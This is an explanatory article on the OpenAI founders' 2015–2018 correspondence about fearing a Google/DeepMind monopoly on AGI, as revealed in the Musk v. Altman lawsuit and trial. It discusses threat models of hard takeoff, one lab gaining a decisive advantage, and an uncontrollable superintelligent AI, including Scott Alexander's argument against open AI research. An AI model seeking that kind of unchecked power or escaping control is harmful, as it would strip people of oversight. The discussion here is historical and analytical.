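# The OpenAI founders' fear of a Google and DeepMind monopoly on AGI, 2015–2018

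## The founders, DeepMind and the lawsuit that made the letters public

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Between 2015 and 2018, its founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to one another that Google and its London laboratory, DeepMind, might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and then keep control of it. They gave this as a reason for OpenAI to exist. The letters stayed private until Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. They came out in batches over the next two years, some in court filings, some in OpenAI's replies to Musk, and the last at a trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

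### The people

In 2015 Musk ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and he became one of OpenAI's large early donors. Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds start-ups. The letters call the firm YC, and OpenAI's working name was "YC AI" until shortly before its launch. Sutskever, a prominent researcher in deep learning (the training of large artificial neural networks), left Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group in California, to lead OpenAI's research. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. At OpenAI he handled hiring and pay, and he wrote much of the early correspondence with Musk. OpenAI had eleven founders, but these four did most of the writing about Google.

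Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman and has led it ever since. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, was its chief executive when it bought DeepMind.

Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the others in 2017, so part of what outsiders know about Musk's position that year comes from her texts. She later sat on OpenAI's board, had children with Musk, and testified at the trial. Andrej Karpathy was a research scientist on the founding team and one of the eight recipients of Musk's congratulatory letter on launch day. He moved to Tesla in 2017.

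### What a monopoly on AGI would be

AGI means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The founders used the term loosely. In 2015 and 2016 they wrote of "the first general AI", "digital intelligence" and "full human level AI". By July 2017 Sutskever was writing "AGI" without defining it, but his list of what was still missing suggests he meant systems that could use knowledge of one subject to learn another, look for underlying causes as a scientist does, and cope with situations outside their training.

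"Monopoly" can mean at least three things. One is *market dominance*, where a company has most of a market, as Google does in web search, but smaller competitors survive. Another is a *technical lead*, where one laboratory can do things its rivals cannot yet do. A third, which the founders feared, is *sole control of AGI*, where one organisation or person decides how the most capable machines are used and nobody else can build their own.

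A company can dominate its market or lead in technology without having sole control of AGI. Its rivals read the same scientific papers and hire from the same universities, and most leads shrink. Google could have gained sole control if its first AGI improved so fast that no one could catch up, which the literature calls a hard takeoff, or if Google used the AGI to stop everyone else from building one. So even a large advantage in Google's wealth or DeepMind's results establishes only part of what the founders feared.

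The founders were not perfectly consistent about whether they feared control by one company or by a few. In April 2016 Musk wrote that the power of AI should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Four months earlier, Altman's draft of OpenAI's launch announcement had warned against concentration "in the hands of the few". On that wording, three or four companies sharing AGI would also have been a bad outcome.

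### Dates

- **2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **25 May 2015:** Altman writes to Musk to suggest an AI project, on the ground that someone other than Google should get there first.
- **11 December 2015:** OpenAI announces itself to the public as a nonprofit.
- **Summer and autumn 2017:** The founders negotiate over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, and the talks break down over how much control Musk would have.
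- **February 2018:** Musk leaves the board.
- **March 2019:** OpenAI creates a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, inside the nonprofit. Investors in it can earn a return up to a fixed ceiling.
- **March 2023:** Musk starts a competing company, xAI.
- **April 2023:** Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain to form Google DeepMind.

### How the letters came out

Musk first sued in a California state court on 29 February 2024, and he brought a new case in federal court that August. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep the laboratory a nonprofit that worked for the good of humanity. OpenAI replied in March 2024 by publishing a few of the founders' letters on its website. In November 2024 Musk's lawyers released far more, including Altman's letter of May 2015, as evidence attached to their court filings.

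OpenAI (2024) published a second post, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, on 13 December. It presents letters and text messages in date order, grouped under headings that give OpenAI's own account of events. An online compilation, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, combines the court exhibits with the letters from OpenAI's two posts so that readers can follow the exchange in order. The letters of November 2015 and February 2016 that appear in both places have the same wording, although the timestamps on one of Altman's messages differ by an hour.

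The parties filed more documents in January 2026, ahead of the trial, and introduced further exhibits during it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported "hundreds of pieces of evidence" over three weeks, most of it about promises, money and control within OpenAI.

### The verdict, and what it left open

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found, after about two hours of deliberation, that Musk had sued too late. He had missed the deadline set by the statute of limitations for his claims of breach of charitable trust (that OpenAI had used charitable gifts for other purposes) and unjust enrichment (that the defendants had wrongly profited). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the deadlines for the three counts as August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors concluded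 Musk had known enough to sue years before he did.

The jury's role was only advisory. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

No one ruled on whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. The Decoder (2026) reproduced the verdict form, on which the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline. A legal commentary in Chinese, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, adds that under the form's instructions, the jurors were to skip the remaining questions once they had found a claim late. No court has therefore cleared OpenAI or found against it. The verdict did not involve DeepMind, and the jury was never asked whether the founders had been right about Google. Gonzalez Rogers had also told the lawyers that existential risk, the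 possibility that AI might destroy humanity or permanently cripple it, was outside the scope of the trial.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but a party can usually appeal only once the whole case has ended. Gonzalez Rogers had divided the case into phases, and the second, which includes antitrust claims by Musk and xAI against OpenAI and Microsoft, was still undecided. On 19 May Musk therefore asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the first phase, which Rule 54(b) of the federal rules permits if she finds "no just reason for delay". On 1 July she appointed a mediator with authority to seek a settlement of everything still in dispute, and a full settlement would leave nothing to appeal. When Mondaq published its account, some time after 10 August 2026, she had not entered the separate judgment and Musk had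 not filed a notice of appeal. The position in December 2026 is uncertain.

News stories from the summer of 2026 about an appeal by xAI concern a different lawsuit. That suit was about trade secrets and the hiring of xAI's staff, as Blumberg reported in July in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*.

The antitrust phase deals with monopoly in the sense of market dominance. Musk and xAI object that OpenAI discouraged its investors from backing competitors and tied itself to Microsoft through exclusive deals for technology and computing power. In an order of 10 June, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that these claims could succeed, given the "fierce competition" in the industry. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, had similarly argued on the day of the verdict that three weeks of testimony about how hard AI companies compete would not help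 Musk prove that anyone had shut competition down. The judge was describing the market of 2026, which has several companies in it, with OpenAI itself among the main competitors. Her remark does not settle what Google might have done with an AGI if it had built one alone, or what a sensible person should have expected in 2015.

### How far to trust the letters

The letters are good evidence of what the founders told one another, because they carry exact dates and were written years before anyone sued. They are weaker evidence of what each man privately believed, because many of them ask for something. Altman's letter of May 2015 sounded out a possible backer. In February 2016 Brockman asked Musk how far to raise salaries against offers from Google and Facebook, and in July 2017 Sutskever argued for a cluster of 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs) in place of the 600 that OpenAI had. The fear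 may have been sincere, but the writers had a reason to put it strongly, since a frightening competitor helps with requests like these.

Both sides chose letters that would help them in a dispute over whether OpenAI had promised to remain a nonprofit, and the letters about Google came out along with the rest. OpenAI's December 2024 post opens with a timeline of twelve events that doesn't mention Google, DeepMind or the founders' worries about them, although both companies come up repeatedly in the letters below it.

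The selection is also biased in a subtler way. Musk wanted to show that OpenAI was founded for the public good, and the founders' wish to keep AGI out of one company's hands supported his case. OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, The Decoder reports. Both sides' arguments were therefore stronger if Google seemed dangerous. Google was not a party to the case, and nobody in the courtroom stood to gain by showing that the founders had misjudged Hassabis.

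Some of OpenAI's headings also go further than the documents beneath them support. One heading, for the summer of 2017, reads "We and Elon agreed that a for-profit was the next step". In the first document under it, a text to Zilis about a meeting with Musk on 13 July, Brockman writes that Musk told him the nonprofit was right early on and "may not be the right one now". The remark is second-hand and suggests Musk was still considering the question. Letters in the post from later that month fit OpenAI's reading better, but even in those Musk answers Brockman's plan for a for-profit only by saying he has "a tentative game plan" to talk over.

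Parts of the letters are redacted. In February 2016 Musk wrote to the others with his estimate of DeepMind's chances, but the passage directly before the estimate is blacked out, so readers can't see any reasons he gave there. Another redaction hides the name of someone who wrote to him in January 2016 to argue that OpenAI's openness policy could make AI more dangerous. It would help to know whether this critic worked for a competitor.

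The founders' conversations are a larger gap in the record than the redactions. Brockman's first long letter to Musk, of 22 November 2015, follows up a telephone call. In July 2017, when Sutskever suggested getting exclusive access to a new kind of chip, he added that the plan was "best to discuss on a call". Nine days later Musk proposed that he and Brockman talk at the weekend. On 11 August 2017, the day an OpenAI program beat leading human players at the video game Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step and asked for a meeting or a conference call the next afternoon. The founders repeatedly stopped writing when they were about to decide something, so any account of what they agreed has to rely on later letters or on memory.

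The witnesses' memories are the weakest part of the record. They were describing events up to eleven years old, and several of them had a great deal to lose. Musk owned a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI was valued at 852 billion dollars and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to OPB. In closing arguments, each side told the jury not to believe the other's main witness. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyer said the defence would fail if jurors could not trust Altman, and that a lawyer for OpenAI called Musk a witness "whom no document and no other witness corroborates". The verdict doesn't show which man to believe, because the jurors never reached the questions that most of that testimony concerned. A letter from 2016 is better evidence of what someone feared than conflicting testimony from 2026.

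## The founders' case in their own words

### Altman's notes of May and June 2015

Altman made the case first, in an email to Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it from the court file. Altman thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the researchers would still earn what a successful start-up pays. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

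In the note, Altman doesn't complain about Google, mention DeepMind or Hassabis, or explain what would go wrong if Google built AGI first. He came closer to an explanation on 24 June, when he described the mission as creating "the first general AI" and using it for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". The worry about Google follows from this, since a company that built the first AGI could keep the power for itself, and Altman wanted individuals to have it. Musk replied "Agree on all", according to the copy that Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* took from the lawsuit.

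Altman left open how the power would reach individuals. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. Five trustees can check one another, which a lone chief executive can't do, but power isn't distributed in any ordinary sense if five people decide how to use the first AGI. The plan makes more sense if Altman meant to spread the benefits of AGI while a small board controlled the technology. Brockman drew that distinction openly in March 2016, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at *Wired*, writing that OpenAI might one day hold back dangerous research but would still give away the benefits.

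The founders also allowed for the chance that their own laboratory would build something dangerous. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, The Verge's running list of trial exhibits, describes an October 2015 letter in which Altman proposed a safety board. The board would hold a "second key", so that OpenAI could not release anything hazardous without its agreement. Musk replied that governance was "critical", because he didn't want to pay for something that went in the wrong direction. In November Altman suggested writing the board's veto into the bylaws and the researchers' contracts. At its best, then, the founders' case was that AGI should come from an organisation that had no shareholders to satisfy and whose board could block a release, and it didn't depend on their being better people than Google's managers.

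### A name, a billion dollars and a launch text

DeepMind came up in the correspondence that November, when Musk and Altman were choosing a name. Musk suggested "Freemind". Field reports that he liked it because it implied everyone would have access to the technology, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Altman had proposed "Axon" or something related to the mathematician Alan Turing, but he told Musk that Freemind "definitely conveys the right spirit", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*.

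The ring comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, where it gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even owners who mean well. If Musk meant it in that sense, he could have objected to DeepMind's approach without thinking badly of anyone who worked there. He didn't tell Altman what he knew of the approach or how he knew it. But he acted as though he believed in the danger, and in the same exchange offered OpenAI sensor data from Tesla's cars and as much of his own time as would be useful, even at the expense of his other companies. He wrote that "action should follow belief" if AI was potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence.

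On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement. He wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and to turn the conversation towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". Musk approved of the text but wrote that OpenAI needed a "much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" beside what Google or Facebook was spending. He proposed announcing a commitment of one billion dollars, added "This is real" and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. Khaleej Times' *Potential spy, Altman striking back* (2026) reports that he later told the court he had given 38 million dollars.

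In his letter, Musk based his argument for the billion dollars on how OpenAI would sound. He named Facebook alongside Google, though none of the founders accused Facebook of wanting to rule the world. The letter is good evidence that he thought a small laboratory would look foolish next to the big companies, but weaker evidence that he feared one of them would take sole control of AGI.

That fear shaped the launch text. In the opening paragraphs he drafted on 8 December, Musk wrote that OpenAI would spread AI as widely as possible, "as an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power was "not overly concentrated". Altman's revision an hour later kept the idea but shortened it to a phrase about "the hands of the few". Neither draft names Google. Musk also told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Both men acknowledged in their drafts that OpenAI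 would pay less than its competitors, so a researcher with an offer from Google needed some other reason to join, and the warning about concentrated power supplied one. Musk and Altman could believe the warning and also find it useful for recruiting, and the drafts don't show whether the danger or the recruiting mattered more to them.

On launch day, 11 December, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI the next day "to try to kill it". He wrote that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people at NIPS", then the largest annual machine learning conference. An hour later he reported that his recruits were in good spirits and felt that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their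 side. To the people at OpenAI, the counteroffers looked like an attack, though any company might raise its offers to keep researchers away from a competitor. They were already describing the contest as one between right and wrong when DeepMind had only tried to hire them.

### DeepMind as the opponent, 2016

Three weeks later an outsider wrote to Musk to dispute his public praise of open-source AI. He argued that open-sourcing it would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* does not name him, but The Verge's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* (2026) identifies him as Hassabis.

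Musk forwarded the message, and within the hour Sutskever accepted much of Hassabis's safety argument. In his reply, which Internal Tech Emails published, he understood the concern to be about a hard takeoff. He reasoned that if an unsafe AI is easier to build than a safe one, open research helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as AGI came closer, and that the "open" in its name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Musk answered "Yup", and neither man mentioned Hassabis's motives in his reply.

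Musk was much more alarmed by February. In a letter on the 19th, which OpenAI later published, he estimated DeepMind's chances and told the others it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate" competitors. Two days later, Brockman asked him how high OpenAI should bid for researchers. Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". In the lines that commentators on the case have quoted most, he added that "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

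The "one mind" could be a person or a machine. If Musk meant a person, he was accusing Hassabis of wanting to rule, which is how PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* reads the line. If he meant a machine, he was describing a future in which a single AI runs the world, which would be frightening even if its makers had the best intentions. Hassabis's record and temperament would be relevant evidence for judging the first claim, and DeepMind's research plans for the second, but Musk offered neither. The only fact about DeepMind in the letter is that it was "obviously making major progress", which he attributed to its talent.

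In another letter from 2016, Musk told Brockman and Sutskever about a dinner with Hassabis that took place before OpenAI was founded. He called it "extremely alarming", according to The Verge. Musk felt far behind, and compared DeepMind to a team in the Super Bowl, the championship game of American football, and OpenAI to the Puppy Bowl, a television programme in which puppies play with toys on a miniature field. He concluded that they had to "step up our game dramatically". The quoted lines don't include what Hassabis said at the dinner.

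When he testified in May 2026, Brockman remembered a different dinner, which he had attended with Musk and Altman to talk about AI. The first question he recalled Musk asking was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?" He told the court that Musk brought Hassabis up "many, many times" in OpenAI's early years and was "very consistent and fixated" on him. Brockman was a defendant, and it suited his side to make Musk look obsessed with a competitor, so his choice of words deserves some caution, but Musk's own letters support the substance of his account. The question also shows that Musk was concerned with whether one man was evil, whereas Altman had asked a few months earlier only which company would finish first. Hassabis led DeepMind throughout these years and until the change of leadership at Google that Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) covered in August 2026.

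By the end of 2016, Musk's fear of DeepMind had given him a reason to abandon OpenAI's nonprofit form, which a year earlier had been part of the answer to Google. In December he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI might not be on a path to catch up. He thought that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move" because people there felt less urgency.

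### China, July 2017

On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about Beijing's plan to have AI "made in China" by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop" and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied that he agreed completely. He proposed that OpenAI remain a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company working on AI and hardware in 2018, and later turn into a "government project". He marked the date of the last step with two question marks.

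The exchange concerns Musk's fear that China would steal AGI, and doesn't mention Google, which he feared would build it. OpenAI could try to finish before Google by working faster, but that wouldn't prevent theft and might only give China something worth stealing. Brockman concluded that OpenAI should grow and eventually come under a state's control, though the founders could instead have concluded that a second frontier laboratory would give China a second place to steal from. He didn't name the state, but presumably meant the United States. He also didn't explain how one government's project would keep AGI "widely distributed", which Musk had given as OpenAI's purpose fifteen months earlier.

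### The moral high ground and the plea to slow Hassabis down, early 2018

By January 2018 Musk had lost patience. On the 31st he wrote to the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that without dramatic action everyone except Google would be "consigned to irrelevance". Brockman replied late that night with the fullest statement of OpenAI's purpose any founder sent in these years. He agreed that they had to change direction and asked for more staff, special hardware and a large data centre. But he called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool and described what they must do to keep it.

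Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit because its duty was to humanity. It should put more work into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and give governments advice that officials could trust, since they distrusted what companies told them. He also hoped OpenAI could keep "the other actors honest and open" by setting an example. That hope is more modest than beating Google to AGI, since a laboratory behind the leader can still shame it into publishing its safety work or explaining its plans.

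Brockman's remarks on safety also imply that some outcomes would be worse than a monopoly. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, and he wanted OpenAI to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook. People who used that Cold War slogan preferred living under communism to dying in a nuclear war. Applied to AGI, it means that OpenAI should let Google win if the only alternative is a race so reckless that it might kill everyone. On this view, a Google monopoly would be very bad but survivable. In his letter of the same day, Musk warned that OpenAI was losing but did not weigh a Google victory against the danger of a reckless race.

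In 2016, DeepMind, Google and several other large companies set up the Partnership on AI, an industry body to discuss the responsible use of AI. Brockman told Musk that Hassabis had created it "to steal OpenAI's thunder", but gave no evidence for this. A founder who thought well of Hassabis could have taken the Partnership as a sign that DeepMind was willing to talk to its competitors. Brockman still suggested the Partnership's head for OpenAI's board because of the credibility she would bring.

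Musk replied the next morning that OpenAI's only real hope was to attach itself to Tesla, and that even then the chance of its becoming "a counterweight to Google" was small. Two weeks later, on 16 February, Zilis tried another approach, in messages that PC Gamer reproduces most fully. She told Musk that the future was very unlikely to go well unless someone held Hassabis back. Doing so was "the only non-negotiable net good action" she could see, and not finding a way felt "fundamentally irresponsible". She thought Musk underestimated his power to influence Hassabis directly "or otherwise slow him down". Musk suggested they talk by phone that night, but added, "I doubt I could do so in a meaningful way." She replied that she would sleep better for having tried.

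It is unclear from the messages how Musk was supposed to slow Hassabis down, though Zilis mentioned a document in which she had listed other things to explore. She also passed on rumours from Altman and others. According to The Verge, she told Musk that some people used private messages on Twitter because they feared Hassabis might spy on their email, and that part of an "inner group" met in a London coffee shop without their phones. Musk heard these rumours third-hand at best, from people who were competing with DeepMind. Even if accurate, they were about distrust in an office and don't show that Hassabis planned to rule anyone.

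The Verge describes Zilis as a member of OpenAI's board at this time, but according to Khaleej Times she joined it only in 2020. In February 2018 she was advising Musk, whose resignation from the board took effect four days after her plea. Altman's plan in 2015 was to build a better laboratory than Google's. Zilis's wording suggests that she, though close to the founders, had moved far from that plan. If slowing Hassabis was the only step she felt sure would do good on balance, she could not have been as sure about OpenAI's own attempt to catch up with him.

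Musk still feared Google's dominance after he left OpenAI. According to The Verge, he wrote in November 2018 that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI as a counterweight and would rely on Tesla, whose billions in cash flow might give it "a dark horse chance to keep Google honest".

### Who feared what

All four founders wanted to keep AGI out of Google's sole control, but they disagreed about what made that prospect frightening.

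| Founder | Main fear | Typical wording | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Google builds AGI first | "someone other than Google" should do it first (May 2015) | A nonprofit that gets there first and shares the benefits |
| Musk | Hassabis and DeepMind rule through AGI | "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (February 2016) | A counterweight with the best researchers and far more money |
| Sutskever and Brockman | Any single person rules through AGI | "AGI dictatorship" (September 2017) | A company that no one person can control |

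The founders objected to different things. Putting a leader Musk trusted in charge of DeepMind would have removed much of his objection, though perhaps not all of it, because he had also fallen out with Larry Page over the dangers of AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk described this quarrel again on the witness stand. Altman's objection in May 2015 was to Google, so a new leader at DeepMind would not have met it, but selling DeepMind to another owner might have. Neither change would have satisfied Sutskever and Brockman, who objected to anyone having unchecked control and in September 2017 raised that objection to Musk himself.

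The founders' views overlapped more than the table suggests. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they shared his worry about Hassabis. Musk wrote of "any one company or person" when he explained OpenAI to a journalist. Altman testified in May 2026 that in 2017 he and his colleagues had not wanted AGI under one person's control, which is Sutskever and Brockman's position. PC Gamer quotes an undated note about "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever", which it attributes to Altman. "Brain" more likely means Google Brain than neural chips, which is the magazine's guess. If Altman wrote the note, he too had come to think of the race as one against Hassabis.

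### The argument in five premises

None of the founders set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their letters, it goes like this:

1. Someone will build AGI, whatever anyone does to prevent it.
2. Google, which owns DeepMind, is far ahead of everyone else.
3. AGI is near, and whoever builds it first could keep control of it.
4. The people who would control it at Google cannot be trusted with it.
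5. A rival laboratory would reduce the danger.

If all five are true, the founders had good reason to start OpenAI, and to do it quickly. They didn't need to be certain of every step. A monopoly on AGI might last forever, while a laboratory costs its donors a sum they can afford to lose. Even a modest chance that Google was about to gain such a monopoly could justify the expense, much as a small chance of fire justifies insurance. Musk's rule about overestimating competitors follows the same logic. But insurance doesn't make fires more likely. If a second laboratory could make things worse, the comparison fails, and the founders were risking more than their donors' money.

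Altman asserted that AGI would come anyway without giving a reason, and Musk did not challenge him. Altman could have argued that many companies and governments wanted the technology and that nobody had the authority to forbid it to all of them. But his own note contains a reason for doubt. He thought about fifty people in the field mattered so much that hiring many of them could decide who finished first. If so, governments or the laboratories themselves might at least have delayed AGI for some years, leaving more time to work on safety. Altman went straight from the claim that nobody could stop AI to a plan for building it. He was preparing a public letter on regulation that June, but he wanted to hold it back until the laboratory was under way.

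The founders argued much more carefully that Google was ahead. They compared staff, money, publications and computing power, often with numbers. This is the easiest part of their case for an outsider to check. They needed the third premise to argue that a lead would become sole control of AGI.

That premise includes one claim about how soon AGI might come and another about whether its first builder could keep everyone else out. The founders discussed the timing, and Musk and Sutskever put odds or dates on it, but they hardly discussed the second claim. Sutskever came closest in his reply to Hassabis's criticism, but he described what would follow if a hard takeoff occurred, and the villain in his example was a stranger who had copied OpenAI's published work. By September 2017, he and Brockman assumed that control of the right company could mean absolute control of AGI. The founders may have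 seen no need to argue the point. A reader commenting on the *OpenAI Email Archives* notes that Musk and Altman had both read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues at length that the first project to build a machine far more capable than people might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world.

The letters contain strong language but very little evidence about whether Google's people could be trusted. Musk wrote of one ring and one mind, and asked his dinner companions whether Hassabis was evil. In the surviving text, he never cites anything Hassabis had said or done as evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule. The nearest thing to evidence is Zilis's rumours, which are weak. Sutskever and Brockman made a better argument about Musk, which was that a person may sincerely intend to give up control of AGI and then change his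 mind once he has it. That argument applies to Hassabis without any claim about his character, but it applies equally to Altman and to the five trustees of his original plan. It therefore supports limits on whoever builds AGI and gives no special reason to prefer OpenAI to Google.

The founders had three ideas of how a rival laboratory would help. In June 2015 Altman wanted OpenAI to build the *first* AGI and use it well. In his answers for *Wired*, Brockman described a balance of power in which "many agents with about the same capabilities" would "keep any one bad actor in check", though he added he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. In January 2018 Brockman hoped OpenAI would lead other laboratories to behave better by its example.

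The balance of power is the most attractive of these because nobody has to trust the winner, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with the fear that made OpenAI seem urgent. If the first builder of AGI can shut everyone else out, a laboratory that gets there even a few months later can't check its power. OpenAI would then have to get there first, and the world would be relying on OpenAI's board instead of Google's. If the first builder can't shut others out, several laboratories could check one another, but Google's lead would also be far less dangerous. The founders could reply that they didn't know which was true, and that a strong second laboratory would be worth having in either case.

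Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla the year before, wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018 that OpenAI might be "making things worse" if it kept publishing its research but couldn't seriously compete with Google. He reasoned that Google could copy each advance almost at once and apply it on a larger scale.

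## The objection that DeepMind was misread and a rival would add danger

After the letters came out in November 2024, Nando de Freitas said the founders had been wrong about DeepMind all along. He had worked there for more than a decade and had reported directly to Hassabis. "Most of what is said about DeepMind in these letters is absolute rubbish," he wrote in a statement that The Decoder added on 23 November to its article *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He described himself and his colleagues as "simply scientists" who wanted to understand intelligence and do good with it.

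De Freitas also accused the founders of bad faith. He wrote that DeepMind had "opened our labs to all these people, especially Elon", and that they had abused its openness. The Decoder quotes no example of the abuse. De Freitas may have meant that Musk learned from DeepMind and then helped to start a competitor, or that Musk used what he had seen there to frighten other people. Musk had seen more of DeepMind than most outsiders. His alarm could therefore be better informed than it looks, but it is also odd that he never mentions in his letters anything he saw in the laboratory.

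De Freitas was well placed to know how DeepMind's researchers talked and what Hassabis asked of them. He no longer depended on Hassabis for a job, since by 2024 he was a vice-president at Microsoft AI, part of OpenAI's largest partner. But he wasn't fully independent, because Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, ran Microsoft AI at the time. His denial is also so broad that it is hard to check. For instance, he presumably didn't dispute Musk's remark that DeepMind was making major progress.

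Even if every scientist at DeepMind was as well-meaning as de Freitas remembered, Google's managers could still have taken control of whatever the scientists built. De Freitas saw this problem himself and thought Sutskever had been prophetic about it. In his view, researchers had supplied the ideas and the code, and their only remaining power was to protest in apps that the same billionaires owned. He agreed with the founders that a few people shouldn't control AI, and he counted Musk among the few. His statement is a serious answer to Musk's suspicion that Hassabis wanted to rule. It has much less force against Sutskever and Brockman, whose fear of a dictatorship didn't depend on anyone at DeepMind having bad motives.

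### Hassabis's letter of January 2016

Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, disputed OpenAI's approach in a letter to Elon Musk on 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI launched. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the letter unredacted, with his name in the "From" line.

He wished Musk's family a happy New Year and congratulated him on landing the Falcon 9, a SpaceX rocket. He then wrote that there were good arguments that Musk's open-source approach to AI, which would let anyone use its code and methods, was "actually very dangerous". He linked to an essay that made some of them and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

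Most of what the trial documents contain about Hassabis comes from his competitors, so his own letter to Musk is valuable. It is polite and concerns safety. Hassabis might have written the same letter if he did want to control AGI alone, since a competitor that published everything would have hindered him, but he offered an argument that Musk could test for himself and invited a rebuttal. In the published exchange, Musk passed the letter to his colleagues and didn't answer Hassabis.

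Google also had a commercial interest in the question. A few months later, Brockman told Musk that Google's "policy people" wanted to talk to him because they feared OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. The Verge reports that Musk was especially keen to know who had called. Google's interest is a reason to examine Hassabis's argument closely, but not to dismiss it, because the essay he relied on was by a blogger who had no laboratory to protect.

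### Scott Alexander's argument against open AI

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog *Slate Star Codex*, published "Should AI Be Open?" on 17 December 2015, six days after OpenAI's launch. The essay, which the Future of Life Institute republished, begins with a fable in which a group of rich and clever people in the 1920s foresee the atomic bomb. They fear that the first country to build one will rule the world, so they pay for their own research. Their physicists discover a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can make from car parts, though a small mistake in assembling it will destroy half the planet. The group is delighted that no government can now monopolise the bomb and posts the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have blown up.

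Alexander meant OpenAI. He quotes an interview with the journalist Steven Levy in which Musk says that "many" AIs are probably better than a few. In the same interview, Altman says he wants AI to be available to everyone rather than "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". The people in the fable also feared a monopoly, and within the story they were right to. But they mistakenly treated it as the only danger, so they chose a solution that made an accident almost certain.

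The argument behind the fable runs as follows:

1. Nobody may be able to control an AI far more capable than people unless its makers have worked out in advance how to make it safe.
2. That work takes time, so a careful team will finish later than a careless team that knows just as much.
3. The careful team can still finish first if it knows more, for example because the best researchers have joined it.
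4. If the careful team publishes everything, it gives up this advantage. The careless team can copy the results and switch on its machine while the careful team is still testing.
5. If AI then goes very quickly from below human ability to far above it, nobody has time to correct the careless team's mistake.

Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control, because many AIs could then keep one another in check, but he doubted that AI would develop that way. He also thought the founders were worrying too early about *who* would use a superintelligent AI, since it would be a great success if anyone could control the first one. On this view, the worst outcome would be an AGI that nobody controlled, which would be far worse than one that Hassabis controlled. A plan to keep the technology from him would therefore be a bad idea if it made that outcome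 more likely.

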